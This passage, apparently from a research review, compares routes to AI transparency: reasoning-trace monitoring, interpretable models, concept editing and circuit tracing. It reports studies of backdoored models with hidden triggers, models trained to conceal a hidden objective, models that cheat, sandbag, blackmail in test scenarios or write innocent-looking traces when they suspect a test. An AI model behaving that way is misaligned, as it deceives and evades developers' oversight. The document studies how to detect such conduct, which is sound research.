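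A model trained to confess might learn to mention professors and leaked answer keys but stay silent about an influence that nobody trained it to report. All these methods also reward the model only on the prompts used in training, so Hubinger's RSA-2048 model could receive the full reward.

The remaining objection is easier to test. Developers can check whether an informative trace helps monitors that weren't used in training, as Anwar's team did. They don't yet know whether the gains last after further training or when a model is trying to evade detection.

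### The norm against making traces look nice

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, recommended that they "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'", all else being equal. Its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that monitoring works only while a model's thoughts match its actions, so developers should avoid training the trace for any purpose except better outputs and actions. The Forum also declined to recommend publishing raw traces, because public reactions might push developers to tidy them up.

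The Forum allowed for an exception for process supervision, which rewards a model's reasoning steps as well as its results. It accepts that this may turn out to be the safer choice even if it makes traces harder to monitor. In the online discussion of Korbak and colleagues' paper, one commenter still favoured rewarding the process on safety grounds, but recalled that perhaps five to ten of the thousands of people at Google DeepMind had shared that interest.

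The evidence supports the norm's main idea better than its exact wording. Baker's experiment and the Google run both show that pressure to keep certain thoughts out of the trace was harmful. But read literally, the norm allows training traces only to improve outputs, so it would also forbid rewarding them for being informative, which has so far made them more useful. A developer could also obey the rule completely and still get misleading traces, as happened with the faulty mathematics grader. The developer would notice only by continuing to check the traces against what the model did.

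## Whether readers form a correct picture of the model

Even an honest reasoning trace or a model built to be readable is useful only if readers draw the right conclusions from it. Legibility, or how easily a reader can follow something, doesn't guarantee this. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, scores traces by their length, repetition and changes of direction, and by whether a weaker model can continue a half-finished trace. A trace could score well on all of these measures and still mislead people, because none of them compares what a reader believes about the model with what the model does.

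Researchers test whether readers have a correct picture of the model by asking them questions with checkable answers. They ask what the model will predict for a new case, whether it has made a mistake, or which step of its reasoning affected its answer.

### A clear model of apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. All versions gave almost identical predictions, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from the number of features or whether they could see the formula.

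In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than participants with the eight-feature black box did. Following them more closely would have helped, since on ordinary apartments the model's predictions were more accurate than participants' final estimates.

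The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by $700,000. People who could see the formula had the information to spot the problem, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than those who saw a black box. The second experiment scaled prices down to typical American levels and found the same thing.

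The effect disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment was unusual, and in that group, seeing the formula no longer made people significantly worse at correcting the model. So a clear model can make its mistakes harder to notice, but a simple change to how people use it may fix that.

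### People who can edit the concepts

A concept bottleneck lets people read and change the named concepts behind a prediction. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. In the study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and 342 told apart two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The table gives the participants' accuracy.

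| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and six editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of help were small enough to be due to chance. Concepts did seem to help people reject the model's wrong answers about emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer, though this difference was barely significant.

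About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raised the editing group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, and the difference from the group that saw only the answer was only just significant. The claim that editing beats an opaque model depends on this comparison, but the people who edited may have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding people who never edited made no difference in the email task. That supports their case, though care might matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

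People were fairly good at finding wrong concepts. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. But correcting a concept improves the answer only if the model uses that concept sensibly. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports on 12 people with expertise in dermatology and 104 people playing blackjack. The participants' edits usually made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's answers.

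Editing also changed how often people agreed with the model without significantly raising their own accuracy. On skin images where the experts edited nothing, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of all images. Furby and colleagues interpret this as too much trust. The experts may also have edited the images where the model looked wrong and left the others alone.

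### Predicting a language model from its explanations

People can often guess a language model's answer from the question alone, so a fair test has to measure how much the explanation improves their predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does this in two rounds. The reader first sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts the model's answer to the changed version. The reader then predicts it again after seeing the model's explanation. If 70 of 100 predictions are right in the first round and 74 in the second, the explanation has raised accuracy by four percentage points.

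*Would this change your answer?* (2026) made a similar comparison using two Qwen models' explanations of their own mistakes and odd behaviour. The readers were five language models of very different ability. The ordinary explanations did not help them. After further training in explaining themselves, the Qwen models gave explanations that helped the weak readers but made the strong ones less accurate. These explanations were specific and confident but often wrong, and the strong readers presumably abandoned better guesses of their own.

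### Noticing what is missing

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice flaws in the reasoning itself. Each of 800 participants read one chain of reasoning about whether the conduct in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers had altered some of the chains by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

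Participants reported a factual or logical error in 69% of the reasoning chains with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, and only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the intact chains. The figure for missing steps may be too low, because a person could notice a gap without calling it a factual or logical error. But language models given the same task also overlooked missing steps far more often than the other flaws, and missing steps were the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six models. Hint tests are also used to detect missing steps.

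People's trust in the system closely followed whether they agreed with its verdict. Those who agreed were somewhat less likely to report an error, though this may be partly because finding an error makes people disagree. Confident wording, such as "without doubt", made people less likely to report errors but did not change how much they trusted the system.

### Clear to people or useful to models

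Real traces are often much longer than these. In interviews reported in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who looked for errors in long traces complained about repetition, sudden jumps and the lack of a summary. Some checked the initial plan, some checked the main assumptions, and one looked for errors where the model kept repeating itself.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found that the traces that helped models most were not the clearest. They fine-tuned four small models on questions about which events happened at the same time, using DeepSeek-R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or correct reasoning generated by a simple program. The original R1 traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models. The program's reasoning gave the lowest accuracy.

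They then asked 100 people, 25 for each kind of trace, to rate five examples on a scale from 1 to 5. R1's traces averaged about 3.4 across the questions on clarity, while the program's reasoning scored between 4.5 and 4.9. Readers also found R1's traces the most mentally demanding, rating them 4.65, compared with 2.31 for the program's.

Four kinds of trace and one type of question are too few to establish a general trade-off. The ratings also measure whether people felt they understood, not whether they actually did. Bhambri and colleagues recommend using traces only to improve performance and producing explanations separately. That goes too far, because a trace that is tiring to read can still contain the evidence a monitor needs, and a separate explanation may be easier to read but wrong.

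### Which step made the difference?

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 people how the sentences in a reasoning trace depended on one another. To prepare each of the 50 questions, the researchers removed earlier sentences one at a time and let the model rewrite a later one. Participants then saw four earlier sentences and had to pick the only one whose removal had changed the meaning of the later sentence.

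One problem asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. In the trace, the model restates these facts, then writes "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and later writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." Removing the remark about breaking the problem down made the model begin looking for something else at that later point. Removing the restatement had no effect, presumably because the model still had the original question, although the restatement seems the natural choice as the source of the later sentence.

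Participants answered correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and none reached 50%. They scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but 21%, worse than guessing, on Qwen3's. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct only 40% of the time.

These scores are poor, but the test is about what makes the model write a particular sentence next. Removing "let me break this down" may change the order of what the model writes without changing how it solves the problem. Someone who chose the restatement would have been wrong about what led to the sentence, but would have had a sensible idea of where the number 60 came from. The study therefore shows that people are bad at predicting how one sentence leads to another, but it is weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

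Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's effect on the answer instead. They stopped the trace before and after a step, let the model finish it 50 times from each point, and counted how often it reached its original answer:

importance = share reaching that answer after the step − share before it

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, but this remark had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which led it to a wrong sign and raised that chance from about 52% to 94% (an importance of 0.42). The two remarks look much alike, so a reader would have little reason to expect such different effects.

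The readers in this study were language models, which rated the importance of every step in solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers compared these ratings with the measurements. A step counted as consequential if it very probably changed the chance of reaching the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps met this threshold in the main test, which used a model with 1.7 billion weights. Because 50 runs give a noisy measurement, even a perfect reader could not get a perfect score. The researchers estimated the best achievable score by using half the runs to predict the result from the other half. The best untrained reader scored about a ninth of that estimate.

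Training the judges on measured examples helped mainly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. In those traces, 55–60% of the steps that the stronger trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the estimated limit of about 61%. In traces that ended in the right answer, 8–16% of the top-ranked steps were consequential, against a limit of 72%. Some of the consequential steps in the wrong-answer traces may have been easy to identify, because they were often the steps where the model stated its answer.

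A step can also be necessary to an argument but have an importance of zero. If a model would get a sum right however it continued, writing the sum down doesn't change its chance of success. A judge who marks that step as important has understood the argument's logic but not what affected the outcome of that run.

The same mistake could matter more when the question is about motive. *Thought Branches* (2025) used repeated runs to study models that resorted to blackmail in a test scenario. Some traces contained sentences about self-preservation, which seem to reveal a motive, but writing these sentences had a negligible effect on what the models decided. The models might still have had that motive without needing to write it down.

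### Would a trained auditor do better?

Most of the people in these studies were online workers or students, and the dermatology experts knew about skin rather than models. Levy and colleagues found no link between accuracy and education, a scientific background or experience with AI. But people can use AI often without practising this task with feedback and good tools, so we can't infer from these results how well a trained auditor would do.

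There are signs that an auditor would do better than the participants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had time to study the clear model's formula, and they saw that it overvalued bathrooms, which the participants missed. They designed their strange apartments around this flaw, which would have been harder to find in a black box.

Tools that look inside the model may also help. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to tell which reasoning steps five models needed to solve mathematics problems and which could be removed. With equal numbers of each, the probes were right at least 80% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the text, was right at most 60%.

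The comparison favours the probes, which learned from labelled examples while Gemini had none. The labels also came from a method that used signals from inside the model, though the researchers repeated the test with other labels. In a separate test, they removed as many steps as possible without losing the right answer. Choosing which steps to remove by Gemini's judgement left more of the trace than removing them in random order, for all five models on both sets of problems. A ranking based on internal signals left less than random order did in nine of the ten cases, usually by only a few percentage points.

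An auditor could use such a probe to check whether a striking sentence mattered before basing an explanation on it. None of these studies gave people a probe and measured whether they then understood the model better.

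## How these routes compare with mechanistic interpretability

Researchers have begun to test whether looking inside a model helps an investigator, which is usually another language model. They have also traced circuits to check what models write about their own reasoning. The simplest example is an addition problem.

### One sum, two methods

Lindsey and colleagues traced the circuit Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59, and found that it estimates the size of the answer and works out the last digit in separate paths. In one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

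When asked how it got its answer, the model described using the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the circuit still contained the same two paths. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without them.

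Someone who believed the explanation would still predict the right answer. Even a wrong answer might be consistent with the explanation. If the model's rough estimate were 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also what a person gets by forgetting to carry the 1. Changing the model's internal activity is more revealing. The same last-digit features help the model predict the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which requires adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

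The model had written no working before it answered, so this tested an after-the-fact explanation rather than a reasoning trace. In a closer test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the prompt mentioned that someone had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but its circuit showed that it had reached 0.8 by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written working changed to match. On an easier problem, which needed only the square root of 64, the working agreed with the circuit and wrong suggestions didn't affect the result.

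Varying the suggested answer would have shown that the working was false, even without a circuit. The circuit also revealed the intermediate steps, but not why the model used the suggestion, because the tracing method doesn't explain why a model attends to one word rather than another.

### Checking traces automatically

Tracing a circuit for every sentence of a long reasoning trace takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, the detector in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces only the circuits behind a few informative words in each sentence. It summarises each circuit as a list of numbers and makes a second list from the model's average internal activity over the sentence. If the two sets of lists imply different relationships between the sentences, the detector flags the trace as unfaithful.

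The detector judged 69% to 78% of traces correctly across four sets of questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged only the text. The detector's lead was about 16 percentage points on logic questions but only about 3 on algebra. A rival method that traced every word ran out of memory on two of the four sets.

These results are weaker evidence that circuits are useful than they look. People labelled the traces by looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness, so the detector learned to reproduce their judgements. Nobody has shown that it can catch a trace that looks sound to a careful reader but misdescribes the computation, which is where circuits would be most useful.

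### Audits with planted flaws

A fairer comparison gives several teams different kinds of access to a model with a known flaw. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model learned from invented documents that reward models, which score answers during training, have odd preferences, such as wanting chocolate in every recipe. It then learned to satisfy these preferences and hide that it was doing so. The team with only ordinary access failed to find the flaw.

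The other three teams all found the hidden goal, but they could both search the training data and look inside the model, so it is hard to know which kind of access mattered. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) later tested automated auditors and found that both were key. The interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activity into features, and it helped only if its own training had included the invented documents. It may therefore have worked partly by finding text that pointed to the hidden goal.

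*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool made of two language models. One describes a piece of internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Auditors with the tool did better than auditors without it, and could succeed without access to the training data. But the tool started as a copy of the flawed model being audited, so it may have inherited some knowledge of that model's training documents.

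The largest comparison, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), covers 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of Haiku's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
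|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the answer with chosen words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Boosting the model's internal signal for honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools looks inside the model. Five tools that do look inside raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, on average, on the models that were easiest to audit. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, they made the auditor slightly worse. Sometimes the auditor failed to use good evidence. With one model that cheated on programming tests, a tool pointed to features for competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about code.

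A stronger auditor might make better use of such tools. The comparison also included no circuit tracing, so its results apply to tools that read or adjust internal activity, not to detailed mechanistic accounts. Ordinary access isn't always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which it wasn't sufficient to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

### Flaws that nobody planted

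Planted flaws may be unusually easy to detect in a model's internals. *Would this change your answer?* tested the same kinds of tool on behaviour that arose naturally. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two variables were named "max" and "min". It misread the program once in 30 attempts when they were named "a" and "b".

The researchers showed Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter the behaviour. In some runs, it could consult one of three tools for reading the target model's activity. None of the tools improved its predictions, and the result was the same with a second target model and with predictors from two other companies.

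A planted flaw often shows up as a concept that nothing in the prompt explains. Here, the causes were already in the prompt, and the predictor needed the link between cause and behaviour. The tools usually mentioned both, but one tool's descriptions explicitly stated the link for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered. The researchers suggest that finding such links may require examining circuits or weights, which they didn't test. They also didn't let the tools alter the model's activity, because that would have been close to running the experiment itself.

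However, a full investigation, with 5 to 15 changes to the prompt, cost only $1 to $2. By contrast, Anthropic reported in 2025 that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### What mechanistic accounts leave out

The accounts also have gaps, even on the quarter of prompts where Lindsey's team got satisfying insight. The tracing method, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), adds an uninterpretable correction wherever the substitute model's activity differs from the original's. The substitute can also contain chains of steps that the original doesn't use.

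These circuits also describe only one prompt at a time. A more ambitious aim is to read the weights themselves, which apply to every prompt. This is difficult because a dense network represents more concepts than it has numbers to store them in, which creates many connections that look meaningful but aren't. Suppose a network stores three concepts in two numbers, as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later part with weights (2, 0) responds to the first concept with strength 2. It also responds to each of the others with strength −1, whether or not that is useful.

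Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such connections in a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights. To make the model readable, they calculated how strongly its words, positions and features affect one another, which gave about 331 million connections. To finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to follow the letters "IN" with "E", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Someone reading the weights would think the model had learned this connection, but it only does harm, and other parts of the model usually outweigh it.

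The researchers measured each connection's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises without it. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful.

Removing the useless connections still doesn't leave a program that anyone could read. In a random sample, nearly half of the connections helped at least slightly on average. Keeping 90% of the total benefit might take only 2.4% of them, but that is about 8 million connections, nearly three times as many as the model has weights. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of basic parts would give a simpler description. The model's training also stopped while its loss was still falling, so a fully trained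 model might contain less interference. Training a model with mostly zero weights avoids some of this complexity, though researchers dispute how well the resulting circuits describe the model.

### How much understanding is enough?

The argument for continuing with mechanistic interpretability is that other evidence covers only the inputs people try, whereas the weights behind a hidden trigger, like the one in Hubinger's RSA-2048 model, are always present. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that outside monitoring can't detect information a model contains but doesn't express.

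A hidden goal can also show in a model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. In the model that Marks and colleagues trained, Lindsey's team found a feature representing the invented research on reward models. It was active in all 100 ordinary conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 when the same text wasn't formatted as a conversation. One of the preferences the model was exploiting was for an added verse in poems. Suppressing this feature and related ones cut the chance that the model would add an unrequested verse from about 48% to 12%.

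This shows that people who already know a model's hidden goal can find a mechanism for it. Ruling out every hidden goal would require a nearly complete account of how the model works, and no one has that even for the one-layer model above.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, favours a more pragmatic approach. Developers usually need enough evidence to decide whether to investigate further or delay a release, rather than proof, and several imperfect checks can provide that evidence. Suppose three checks each miss 30% of problems. If they fail independently, only 2.7% of problems (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all three. If they all miss the same problems, the second and third checks add nothing.

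The approach therefore depends on whether the checks fail together. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 25 experts for the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies more than 20 ways current evidence could weaken. Some would damage several checks at once. For instance, a model that recognises tests can behave well in them and may also write a more innocent-looking reasoning trace. The report describes these traces as the most informative signal for now, though models have since become harder to monitor. It considers methods that examine a model's internals promising but too immature to make up for the loss, although developers have started to use some simple detectors in products.

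Internal evidence is most valuable when its errors differ from those of other evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their tool to Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. On seven of them, the tool found signs of the model suspecting a test without writing this down in more than 5% of transcripts. However, it also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding work, and its descriptions often contain false details. These figures are therefore better for comparing evaluations than for judging a single transcript.

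Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2025 that reverse-engineering describes models at the wrong level. He sees a large model as a complex system that people will understand better through broad patterns in its activity than through neurons and circuits. Weather forecasters similarly predict storms from pressure and humidity without following individual molecules. The interference results support his argument, since breaking a tiny model into readable parts made it about a hundred times larger.

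But forecasters know how pressure and humidity produce storms. The tools in *Would this change your answer?* described patterns of activity but seldom showed which ones caused the behaviour. A higher-level account would need to include these causes. Researchers can test for them by changing the patterns, as Lindsey's team did when it replaced the pattern for Texas with the one for California. This doesn't require tracing a full circuit, so the most useful level of explanation may lie between describing patterns and tracing circuits.

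### What must understanding contain?

John Wentworth objected to *Transparency Trichotomy* on the grounds that nobody knows what kind of understanding would rule out bad behaviour. His objection applies to all these positions, and he argued that it affects inspection, training and architecture. Inspectors can identify filters in an image network but probably couldn't tell if those filters were wired together into a search algorithm. A developer who wants to train for transparency doesn't know what to measure, and one who wants a readable architecture doesn't know which properties would provide the right kind of understanding.

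Xu agreed that it was more or less the same problem and that his post had made almost no progress on it. But he said the choice of route still matters, because how you plan to produce an understandable model determines what kind of understanding you look for.

In their work on interference, Turner and colleagues judged each connection by its effect on ordinary training text. Like pruning on normal tasks, their method would discard the RSA-2048 model's check for the secret factors. That standard is reasonable for learning how a model writes English but poor for finding a hidden trigger. Xu is right that the purpose has to guide the search, but Wentworth's question still has no answer when the purpose is to rule out hidden aims.

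Xu also expected in 2021 that training penalties would contribute most to making large models transparent, because methods that make good use of computing power tend to outperform others. So far, researchers have tried such penalties mainly on small networks, while people read the reasoning traces of the largest models every day.

| Route | What it explains | Cost in performance and labour | Largest model tried | When training works against it |
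|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying what training favours | Tendencies across training runs, not how one model computes | No loss of performance, but many training runs | At least 32 billion weights, in fine-tuning experiments | There is no score to game, but small changes in training can alter the outcome |
| Transparency penalties | Whatever property the penalty measures | Often little accuracy lost; the tree penalty roughly doubled training time or more | A version of GPT-2 | The score can improve while the model stays obscure |
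| Readable architectures | How named concepts affect each word, or a few complete circuits | Lower test scores for concept models; 100 to 1,000 times the computation for sparse ones | 8 billion weights | Concepts can carry hidden information or drift from their names |
| Reasoning traces | Steps that the model needs, or tends, to write down | Cheap to read, with no change to the model | Leading released models, including GPT-6 Astra | Models can learn to cheat without mentioning it |
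| Mechanistic interpretability | Internal parts and steps behind selected behaviours | No loss of performance, but hours of work per short prompt for circuits | Claude 3.5 Haiku for circuits; leading Claude models for reading activity | Unsettled for circuits; training against confession made other internal tools less useful |
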